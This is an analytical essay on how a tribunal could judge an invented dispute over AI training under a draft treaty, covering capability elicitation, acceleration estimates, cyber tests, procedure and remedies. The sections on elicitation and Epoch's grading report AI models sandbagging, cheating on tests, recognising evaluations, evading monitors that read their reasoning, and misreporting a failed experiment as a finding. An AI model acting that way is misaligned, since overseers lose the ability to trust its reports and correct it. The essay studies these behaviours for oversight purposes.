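| Tasks solved | 8 of 50 | 36 of 50 |

These experts tested the same weights and honestly reported 16 and 72 per cent. Their results differed because a capability test, unlike a power meter reading, depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show the most it can do.

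### How elicitation changes the result

The number of attempts could explain the whole gap. If the model had a 16 per cent chance of solving each task on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.83

Suppose a model solves eight of 50 tasks when it gets one attempt at each. If it has an independent 16% chance of solving any task on each attempt, ten attempts would solve about 41 of the 50, more than the complainant's experts found. But if it always solves the same eight tasks and never solves the others, ten attempts would still give eight. The tribunal should therefore ask for the result of every attempt as well as the totals.

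Scoring a model on the best of ten attempts is fair if the user can easily tell which attempt is best. A researcher who wants faster training code can time all ten versions and keep the quickest. A doctor who gets ten different diagnoses has no such check, so a test of medical ability should count the typical attempt.

A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds on average once in ten attempts has a 28 per cent chance of failing twelve times in a row, but somebody who makes a hundred attempts with it will almost certainly succeed at least once. Passing a test is better evidence that a model has the ability, provided the testers have ruled out cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote out during tests. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely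 to be underperforming on purpose.

### Models that hold back

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, can come from the model or from its owner. A state could train its model to do badly at AI research unless the prompt contained a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built models locked this way in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) and found that training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability.

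A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its published account of testing the model, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model underperformed, since it could also lead the model to perform better. The evasion is more troubling for a tribunal, because METR's check on GPT-5 relied on reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

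*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried out ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify the underperforming ones but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Training the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration restored their full performance, but training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

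The complainant's experts were therefore right to give the respondent's model some extra training. Training on their 500 examples, at 10,000 tokens each, took about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the draft's reporting threshold. The experts should also train a published model of similar size and initial score on the same examples, to find out whether the examples revealed an ability or taught one. If the respondent's model improves far more, it probably had most of the ability already, though this would not prove that anyone had hidden it.

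### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if the company sees, or expects to see, its models improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

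In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

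That review was part of a larger investigation. From August to October, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Their main measure of progress was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on an estimate of about two, and wrote that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

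Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The disagreement is mostly about definitions. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without accepting that the doubling had already happened. METR also used a different baseline, comparing recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI had much effect. If that earlier rate was 1.2 times METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 would become about 1.6. The difference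 between 1.97 and 2 in the August dispute is smaller than the uncertainty in the data.

Conclusions also depend on which models are in the data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the released models alone could be explained by one sudden jump, with progress otherwise unchanged. Adding unreleased models made that explanation hard to maintain and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A complainant that could test only a respondent's public models would have the same gap in its evidence.

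Secrecy keeps outsiders from settling the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. But much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Judges who saw all the evidence would be better informed but might still disagree.

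An expert can also accept a party's conclusion without accepting the party's proof. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. A tribunal should ask each expert, as separate questions, whether a claim is true and whether the party has proved it.

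### Epoch AI's two rankings

Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results against what it expects of employees. A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to a model (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models averaged 65 per cent in October, which Hong and colleagues still count as failure because a person would have to find and fix the mistakes.

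Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported the November results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

This gap arises because benchmarks tend to use questions that are easy to mark, while the hand-graded tasks require judgement. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A program that checked only whether the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed the mistake.

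A single index score also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering. A tribunal interested in AI research might care more about the software score. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes another benchmark, with 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on it, though Kan and colleagues call the model bad at software engineering.

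The October round of hand grading had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. With equal weights, completely failing two tasks that another model did perfectly would produce an 18-point gap. The graders also judged by their own organisation's standards, and another employer might have accepted a cluttered chart. Opposing lawyers could each cite Epoch AI, one to argue that the two models are equal and the other that Fable 5.2 is clearly better.

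### The test called Zero Energy

AISI builds simulated company networks and has AI models try to break into them. A model first defeated a small, weakly defended network in April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had defeated a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

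*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Even twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent.

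AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. It concludes that the test does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

A complainant could cite this test to show that the model can break into a hardened network, and a respondent could answthat nobody has shown it can break into one that a security team is defending. Both would be right, because the treaty would not have defined what "can" means. A state that holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards, so testing without them is the right way to judge what a state could do with it. The lack of a security team in the test matters more, because real defenders might notice an intruder and shut it out.

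The head start is a flaw in the method, and AISI could check its effect by repeating the test without it. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the head start alone doesn't explain the successes. Because AISI disclosed the test conditions, experts could debate each one instead of whether to believe the result.

### How a tribunal could resolve the conflict

A tribunal can appoint its own experts. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ sent naval officers to the Albanian coast to find out whether lookouts would have seen ships laying mines. The officers reported that lookouts at three named posts must have seen the ships if they had binoculars and kept a normal watch in normal weather. An expert on AI should state the conditions of a finding just as precisely. The tribunal should ask what the model can do with given tools, time and money, because an unqualified yes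 or no would hide most of the disagreement.

Independent experts may be hard to find, because few people have tested leading models and many of them depend on developers for access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto publication of their review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic made no redactions. One member of METR's November team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but a tribunal should choose experts whose access doesn't depend on either party, and the treaty should oblige the respondent to give those experts access.

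Judges can also question opposing experts together. Australian courts often do this, usually after the experts have written a joint statement of where they agree and disagree. In the invented dispute, such a statement would quickly show that one side counted a single attempt and the other counted the best of ten. The ICJ missed this opportunity in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pollution from a pulp mill. Both governments presented their scientists as advocates, so nobody could cross-examine them, and two judges criticised the court for trying to resolve the science without expert help. Joint questioning works best on disagreements over definition and method. It produces no new data, and judges can be persuaded by the more fluent expert even when the other is better.

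A joint test on the preserved weights would produce new data. A sensible procedure has four steps:

1. An expert checks the weights against the fingerprint of the checkpoint that the technical body holds.
2. The two sides agree in writing on the tools, time, number of attempts and scoring, and on which results would prove the claim.
3. Neutral experts write new tasks that neither side has seen.
4. Each side's team gets the same computing budget to bring out the model's best performance, and the experts record every attempt.

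A respondent could still hand over a model whose full abilities are locked behind a password, or keep back the software that makes it most useful. Its own team has no reason to try hard to show what the model can do, so the complainant's result would usually be the better guide to the model's limits. Getting that result means letting a rival's experts work with the model for days, ideally on a computer they can't take away. No one can run the test if the respondent has deleted the weights and the technical body has no copy.

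Drafters could put the test in the treaty, which would avoid arguments over procedure and let states know in advance what they must not build. But developers could train their models to pass or fail the test, and any fixed test would soon be out of date. AISI had expected Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, to hold "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Epoch AI removed a chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try. Anthropic's models now score so high on its best task-based tests of research ability that the tests no longer distinguish between them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

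Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Some tests are defective from the start. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, it approved one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

Article XIII handles this better than a fixed test would, because it lets the technical body update its methods. If a test result could lead to a finding of breach, the draft would need another safeguard, since a state shouldn't lose a case over a test invented after it trained its model. The body could publish each version of the test and apply the one in force when it approved the run. It could use newer versions to decide on future precautions.

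### When to judge capability

A model's abilities can grow after training ends. Its weights stay the same, but people write better software to run it, connect it to new tools and learn how to divide work among many copies. A model that solved 8 tasks when its training finished might, two years later, solve 20. International cases often take several years, so a tribunal that tested the model at the hearing might find an ability that nobody could have brought out when the respondent built it.

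The date as of which the tribunal should judge a model depends on what the treaty forbids. If it forbids training a model with a certain ability, the tribunal should judge the model as it stood when training ended, using the best tools available at the time. The technical body should therefore archive the leading test software every few months. If the treaty forbids possessing or using such a model, the tribunal should test it with current tools, because the danger is current. A state could then break the treaty without doing anything new, if newer tools find the ability in a model it already has. The treaty should therefore give the state a fixed period, perhaps 60 days from the new result, to report the model and secure it before it is in breach.

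Drafters could also copy Anthropic's policy and take a developer's expectations into account. A state would then have to act when it forecast that a model would soon cross the threshold, and a tribunal could use its forecasts as evidence. However, this would give states a reason not to make forecasts, unless the treaty required them.

Public release is a poor date to use for any of these rules. Brinsa reports that METR's investigators recorded when each unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees. A developer can use a model for research from that day, even if it never releases the model.

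### Testing the respondent's model

The tribunal should order a joint test with new tasks, because the two sides' experts measured different things. The respondent's experts measured what a casual user would get from the model in an hour, and the complainant's measured what a determined government could get from it. If the issue is whether a state has built something dangerous, the complainant's test conditions are closer to the right ones.

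Suppose the parties agree on 50 new tasks, eight hours per attempt and the best software available when training ended. The respondent's model solves an average of 9 tasks before the extra training and 24 after it. A published model of similar size improves from 8 to 11 after training on the same examples. The tribunal could find that the respondent's model had a substantial ability that ordinary prompting didn't bring out. It would need more evidence to find that the respondent had concealed the ability, since training the model for medicine might have left some of it undeveloped.

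Solving 24 programming tasks also doesn't show that a model would greatly speed up AI research. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR estimated that progress in the company's models had sped up only about twofold. Researchers still have to choose what to try and wait for experiments to finish. To prove that the model speeds up research, the complainant would need evidence from a real research project, such as how long similar work took with and without the model.

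The complainant could still argue that Article I requires less. Scher and colleagues extended it to activities that "materially advance toward ASI" because nobody knows where the point of no return is. The tribunal should therefore have the experts give the same 50 tasks to the best model whose weights were already public when the respondent began training. If that model solves 40 of them, the respondent's model is well behind one anyone could download, and the complainant has not shown a material advance. The comparison wouldn't help the respondent under a law like the Sanders-Casar bill, which bans possessing a system with a listed ability even if many others have one.

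## What a ruling can do after training has ended

The respondent finished its last run two months before the complaint reached the tribunal, so no ruling can stop the training. The tribunal can still decide whether the training was lawful and what should happen to the weights. How much a ruling achieves depends largely on how quickly the tribunal issues it.

### How long runs and cases last

The respondent's later runs took 2.3 days each. Larger runs take longer: judging by the chip hours DeepSeek reported, it pre-trained V3 for about 54 days. Epoch AI found that since 2020 the time developers spend training leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027 and then stop getting longer. A developer who waits can use better algorithms and cheaper chips, so beyond that length a run that starts later overtakes one already under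 way. (Epoch AI's range for the limit is 6 to 14 months.)

A treaty that froze algorithms and chip designs would weaken the reason to keep runs short. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the most that their draft lets anyone keep unmonitored, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An ordinary court might rule on that run before it ended.

| Training run or proceeding | Duration |
|---|---|
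| One of the respondent's later runs | 2.3 days |
| Emergency arbitration, Stockholm rules | 5 days |
| Emergency arbitration, International Chamber of Commerce rules | 15 days |
| The respondent's pre-training run | 20 days |
| ICJ's first interim order on Gaza | 4 weeks |
| Pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 | About 54 days |
| Longest efficient run, by Epoch AI's estimate | About 9 months |
| ICJ, India v. Pakistan | Just under 1 year |
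| ICJ, four Arab states v. Qatar | 2 years |
| ICJ, Argentina v. Uruguay (pulp mill) | Nearly 4 years |
| ICJ, Bosnia v. Serbia (genocide) | Nearly 14 years |

The two quickest ICJ judgments in the table came in appeals from the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. Both judgments concerned only whether that council could hear a case. The pulp-mill and genocide cases are better guides to a dispute over AI training, because the judges in those cases had to settle contested facts.

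The ICJ can act sooner by issuing an interim order, which binds the parties until judgment. To do so, it must find that it probably has jurisdiction, that the claim is plausible, and that irreparable harm could occur before it rules on the case. In December 2023, South Africa brought a case accusing Israel of genocide in Gaza, and the court issued its first order four weeks later. But on 20 October 2025, nearly two years after the case began, the court extended the deadline for Israel's written defence, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025).

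The ICJ's fastest interim order took about a day. Germany asked the court on 2 March 1999 to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, and the court ordered a stay the next day. Arizona executed him within hours. In 2001 the court ruled for the first time that its interim orders are legally binding, but states still ignore them. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, points to Russia's disregard of the orders in Ukraine's genocide case.

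Commercial arbitration has a faster procedure, in which an institution appoints an emergency arbitrator before the full panel exists. The deadlines in the table run from when the arbitrator receives the file. The International Chamber of Commerce excludes treaty claims from its procedure, but investors have used the Stockholm procedure against Moldova and Ukraine. An AI treaty could include a similar procedure.

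### The shooting down of flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, a surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where government forces were fighting armed groups backed by Russia. The attack killed all 298 people on board, including 80 children, according to Government.nl's *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026). Russia has denied involvement ever since.

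The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine investigated the MH17 crash together. They had plenty of evidence outside Russia's control, including wreckage, intercepted telephone calls and photographs of the missile launcher on public roads. In 2022 a Dutch court sentenced three men, two of them Russian, to life in prison. The Moscow Times' *Russia Files ICJ Appeal Over MH17 Plane Crash Ruling* (2025) reports that Russia has refused to extradite them.

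The governments also brought claims against Russia itself. The Netherlands applied to the European Court of Human Rights in 2020 and, together with Australia, to the ICAO Council in March 2022. Russia withdrew from the council's proceedings in June 2024, calling them "this farce" and saying it would not recognise any decision, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia leaves debate between Australia and Netherlands in case about MH17 downing* (2024).

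On 12 May 2025 ICAO's council voted that Russia had broken the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which forbids using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO said the council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between states. On 9 July the European Court held Russia responsible for the deaths, for failing to investigate them properly and for adding to the relatives' suffering by its denials, according to Government.nl's *European Court of Human Rights* (2025). The court left damages for later. A Kremlin spokesman said Moscow would ignore the judgment because "we consider it void", as *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine* reports.

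But Russia appealed the council's decision to the ICJ on 18 September 2025, arguing that the Chicago Convention does not apply in armed conflict. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia also challenges the standard of proof, the handling of evidence and the finding that it was behind the attack.

The first argument relies on Article 89, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention?*, replies that a state should not gain this freedom through a war it started. He concedes that this would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was already the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The council answered more narrowly, accepting that military operations do not break the rule on civil aircraft if they comply with the laws of war. On its reading, Russia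 could therefore lose even if the court agrees there was an armed conflict.

The appeal has suspended the council's decision. A Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman quoted in ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) says the case has now reached the merits. The Hague Insider's *Dutch government’s MH17 costs rise to €220 million* (2026) reports that the Dutch government has spent more than €220 million on the MH17 disaster and that Russia is delaying the compensation proceedings.

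The first finding against Russia as a state took almost eleven years. The relatives still have good reason to want these rulings, because a late judgment can name those responsible and award damages. A late ruling on AI training would face two further difficulties. The respondent could have used and copied its model throughout the case, and the complainant would have far less evidence from outside the respondent's control.

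### Deadlines in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft is much faster, at least at the start. Under Article XI, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Under Article X, it must open a suspected site within 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection. Other parties may watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles as they leave. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

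An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the respondent's 70-gigabyte model abroad in about a minute. Searching vehicles would not stop that transfer, though it would have worked well for missile parts.

The technical body can also order a state to pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. It does not have to find a breach first, and its staff may already be watching the run. This is probably the draft's most useful power, but it works only on ongoing runs that the body knows about.

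These deadlines bind the accused state but not the Council. An inspection and a finding of breach both need the Council's consensus. If the accused state is the United States or China, it can block either one and can also veto a pause order, so the complaint could stall by the sixth day.

The Chicago Convention's dispute rules, reproduced in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, forbid council members to vote on disputes to which they are parties. That rule would not be enough for the MIRI draft's Council, which starts with two members. If one accused the other, the accuser would be the only judge left. The Council would need several more members, or the treaty would have to send such cases to an outside tribunal.

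Under the Chicago Convention, an appeal suspends most of the council's decisions, as it did in the MH17 case, but a decision that an airline is breaking the rules normally stays in force unless a higher body reverses it. An AI treaty could likewise keep pause orders in force during an appeal and suspend only penalties that the appealing state could not recover if it won.

### Acting before a ruling

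A state that expects a veto may act without waiting. Article XII of the draft lets a state take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The state may sabotage the project by hacking, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military force.

Under the article, the action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the state must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement of its targets and when it will stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States or China could again block any finding that its own strike was unjustified.

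Scher and colleagues argue that states would act in self-defence whatever the treaty said, so it is better for the treaty to state the conditions. They also expect the threat to deter violations, and hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling. Their argument is strong if the danger is what they believe it is, because going to court would be useless once people had lost control of a superintelligence.

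The main argument against using force is that governments get the facts wrong, as the United States and Britain did about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Even a strike on a real target can backfire. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce material for nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then expanded its weapons work in secret, and inspectors learned how far it had progressed only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the bombing delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to build one.

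Article XII also has a legal problem. The UN Charter, which prevails over any other treaty, recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. The parties might have consented in advance to strikes on their own data centres, though lawyers would dispute whether a state can do that, and states outside the agreement have not consented. A strike would also destroy the logs and meters that a tribunal needs, while leaving intact every copy of the weights held elsewhere.

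The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow a milder response, called countermeasures. An injured state may suspend some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer, such as promised deliveries of chips, until the wrongdoer complies. Countermeasures must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and free of force. If a state takes them without a ruling and its accusation turns out to be false, it is itself in breach.

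An AI treaty could allow reversible measures from the first day but permit force only against a large training run that is still under way, and only after the responsible state has refused both a pause and an inspection. Neither such a clause nor the MIRI draft would justify attacking the respondent in the hypothetical dispute, because the training is over and nobody has produced credible evidence that the respondent was trying to build superintelligence.

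### Whether the breach continues while the weights exist

Article 14 of the Commission's articles separates a completed breach from a continuing one. A completed breach ends when the act ends, even if its effects last. For example, an unlawful killing is complete at once, while an unlawful detention continues until the prisoner is released.

The MIRI draft forbids states to "conduct" training runs above the limits or to permit others to do so. The breach therefore probably ends when the run does, and the weights are a lasting effect of it. Miotti's draft also forbids possessing the weights, so under it the breach would continue for as long as the state kept a copy.

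A state must stop a continuing breach, however burdensome that is. After a completed breach, it still owes restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before, but a tribunal can refuse restitution that is impossible or whose burden is out of all proportion to its benefit. Whether the breach is continuing or completed also affects countermeasures, which an injured state must suspend once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a tribunal with binding powers. Under the MIRI draft, then, the complainant might have to resume its chip deliveries when the case begins, while the respondent keeps using the model.

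In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, a tribunal dealt with a breach that had ended before it ruled. French agents had sunk the Greenpeace ship in New Zealand in 1985. Under a settlement the next year, France had to keep two of them on a Pacific island for three years, but it took both home early. The tribunal ruled in 1990 that their absence had been a continuing breach. By then the three years were over, so it didn't order France to send them back. It declared the breach publicly and recommended that France pay $2 million into a fund to promote friendly relations between the two countries.

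Article IV requires a state that discovers a run "above the designated thresholds" to report it. If that phrase includes the 10²² reporting threshold, the respondent would remain in breach until it reported the alleged sixth run, and a tribunal could still order it to do so years later.

### Remedies when the product is a file

If the Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it demand more monitoring or restrictions, require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. The list is open-ended but does not mention deleting the weights, which most complainants would ask for first.

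| Remedy | If someone has secretly copied the weights | If someone has published them | If someone has distilled the model into another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes only the copies that inspectors find | Almost no effect | Leaves the new model untouched |
| Surrender of chips | Prevents large new runs; the model can run on the chips that remain | Restrains the respondent only | Makes it harder for the respondent to repeat |
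| Added monitoring | May detect a copy at a declared site | May detect further training at declared sites | Helps if developers must declare where their training text came from |
| Compensation | Possible if the complainant proves a loss | Possible, but the loss is hard to trace | Possible, but the loss is harder still to trace |
| Declaration of breach | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible, but covers the new model only if the treaty does |

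Domestic law has a precedent for ordering deletion. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-app company, delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. A company that lies about deleting a model risks prosecution in its own country. A state that lies faces less risk, and no inspector can prove that it kept no copy. A deletion order should therefore make any later use of the weights a new breach. If the model turned up again, tests of whether two models share an ancestor could then identify it.

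In the invented dispute, the respondent's pre-training run was lawful on its own, so restitution would not require it to delete everything. If the tribunal treats the four later runs as one, the respondent could keep the last checkpoint from before their combined total passed the post-training limit, but would have to delete everything after it. Its cluster could redo the deleted training in 6.3 days, so deletion would achieve little without monitoring.

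Taking away the cluster would prevent this more reliably. With 16 unmonitored H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the respondent would need about three and a half years to repeat its pre-training. It could still run the finished model, which barely fits in the memory of a single H100.

Compensation covers financial losses, and international courts don't award punitive damages. A complainant might show that its own companies lost sales because they obeyed the limit, but it would struggle to prove how much. The process can also be slow. The ICJ held Uganda responsible for its military activities in the Congo in 2005 but didn't set the compensation, $325 million, until 2022. Drafters could avoid having to prove losses by setting a fixed payment for each unit of computation above the limit. The payment would have to be large, since the respondent's five runs cost only about $1.4 million.

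A bare declaration of breach is the only remedy that copying the trained model cannot defeat, though it looks like the weakest. It would give other states a lawful basis for sanctions and show how the tribunal reads the treaty, including when it counts several runs as one. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ treated its declaration that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty as sufficient satisfaction in itself.

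A respondent may even escape the declaration by making a promise. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over atmospheric nuclear tests. France ignored an interim order and tested again, then announced that it would stop. In 1974 the ICJ held that the announcement was binding and left the court nothing to decide, so the court never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful. A treaty should let a tribunal rule on past training even if the state promises not to repeat it.

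### Falling costs and changed limits

A long case may also outlast the reason for the limit. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling about threefold a year, a model as capable as the respondent's would require, after *t* years,

1.02×10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP

The compute needed to train an equivalent model falls below the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP after 4.2 years. Anyone could then lawfully train one in about 18 days on 16 H100s without telling the technical body. Epoch AI's range for the rate of decline, twofold to sixfold a year, puts that date between 2.6 and 6.7 years away. The MIRI draft's research restrictions would delay it if they worked.

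Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that as the computation needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden facilities becomes intractable before any other part of enforcement. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. The respondent's cluster has a tenth as many chips. If a tribunal ordered the respondent to delete its model after four years, dozens of undetected groups might already have similar models.

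That affects the remedy more than the verdict. The respondent would still have had the model for four years while states that obeyed the agreement did without. A tribunal could reasonably declare the breach and restrict the respondent's future training, but refuse to order deletion because it is no longer worth enforcing.

The limits may change during the case. Under Article 13 of the Commission's articles, a tribunal applies the obligation that bound the state when it acted. If the technical body later lowers the limit to 5×10²³ FLOP, the respondent's pre-training run does not become unlawful. If the body raises the limit to 3×10²⁴, an earlier excess remains a breach, but ordering the respondent to delete weights it could now lawfully train again would be pointless.

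Under a ban on possession, however, lowering the limit would make existing models illegal overnight, so the treaty would have to give states time to declare and secure them. The director-general's thirty-day emergency changes could also make existing models illegal, and a state could delete a model that became lawful again a month later. Sealing the weights during an emergency change would be more sensible.

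### What to preserve from the first day

A tribunal can still decide a case after four years if the evidence has survived. The ICJ has ordered this kind of preservation before. In 2020 it told Myanmar to prevent the destruction of evidence about the alleged genocide of the Rohingya. For a training run, the first order should cover:

- all checkpoints and the final weights
- the training code, scoring programs, prompts and data lists
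- scheduler logs, backups and crash reports, including entries for deleted jobs
- the original readings from power meters and network equipment
- records of who opened or copied the weights, and of large outgoing transfers
- the test software available at the time
- sworn statements from the engineers and the whistleblower

The technical body should receive fingerprints of all the files the same day. It could ask for the checkpoints immediately, because the draft doesn't require a Council vote for this, though a member could still veto the request.

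The weights are the main evidence, but they are also what the complainant wants deleted. The parties could encrypt one copy and divide the key among the respondent, the complainant and the tribunal, so that none of them could open it alone. The respondent would then delete or seal its working copies, and the tribunal would destroy the encrypted copy at the end of the case if it ruled for the complainant.

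The first order must also forbid the respondent to publish the weights or send them abroad. A state that expects to lose has an incentive to publish them, since that would make deletion pointless and might earn it some goodwill.

### The invented dispute on two timetables

Suppose the treaty provides for an emergency judge and a ruling within three months, or suppose the case takes as long as the pulp-mill dispute did.

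| | Fast timetable | Slow timetable |
|---|---|---|
| First order to preserve evidence | 5 days after the complaint | 4 weeks |
| Ruling | 3 months | 4 years |
| Computation then needed for an equal model | 6.5×10²³ FLOP | 1.05×10²² FLOP |
| Deletion | Worth ordering if the weights have not spread | Probably pointless |
| Added monitoring | Stops the respondent from repeating the runs | Useful if limits on such models still matter |
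| Declaration | Guides states planning similar runs | Settles responsibility |

Under the fast timetable, the emergency judge orders the respondent on day 5 to seal the weights and keep its records. Inspectors could enter the data centre about two days later if the Council agreed. If the respondent can veto the inspection, the tribunal would need its own power to order access, and the states would have to grant that power when they consent to its jurisdiction.

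Suppose the tribunal finds after three months that the four later runs were a single run above the post-training limit. It should order the respondent to return to its last lawful checkpoint, delete the later ones, and accept network taps on its cluster for several years. The respondent would lose what it gained from the breach, but its rivals would still need a substantial run to match it.

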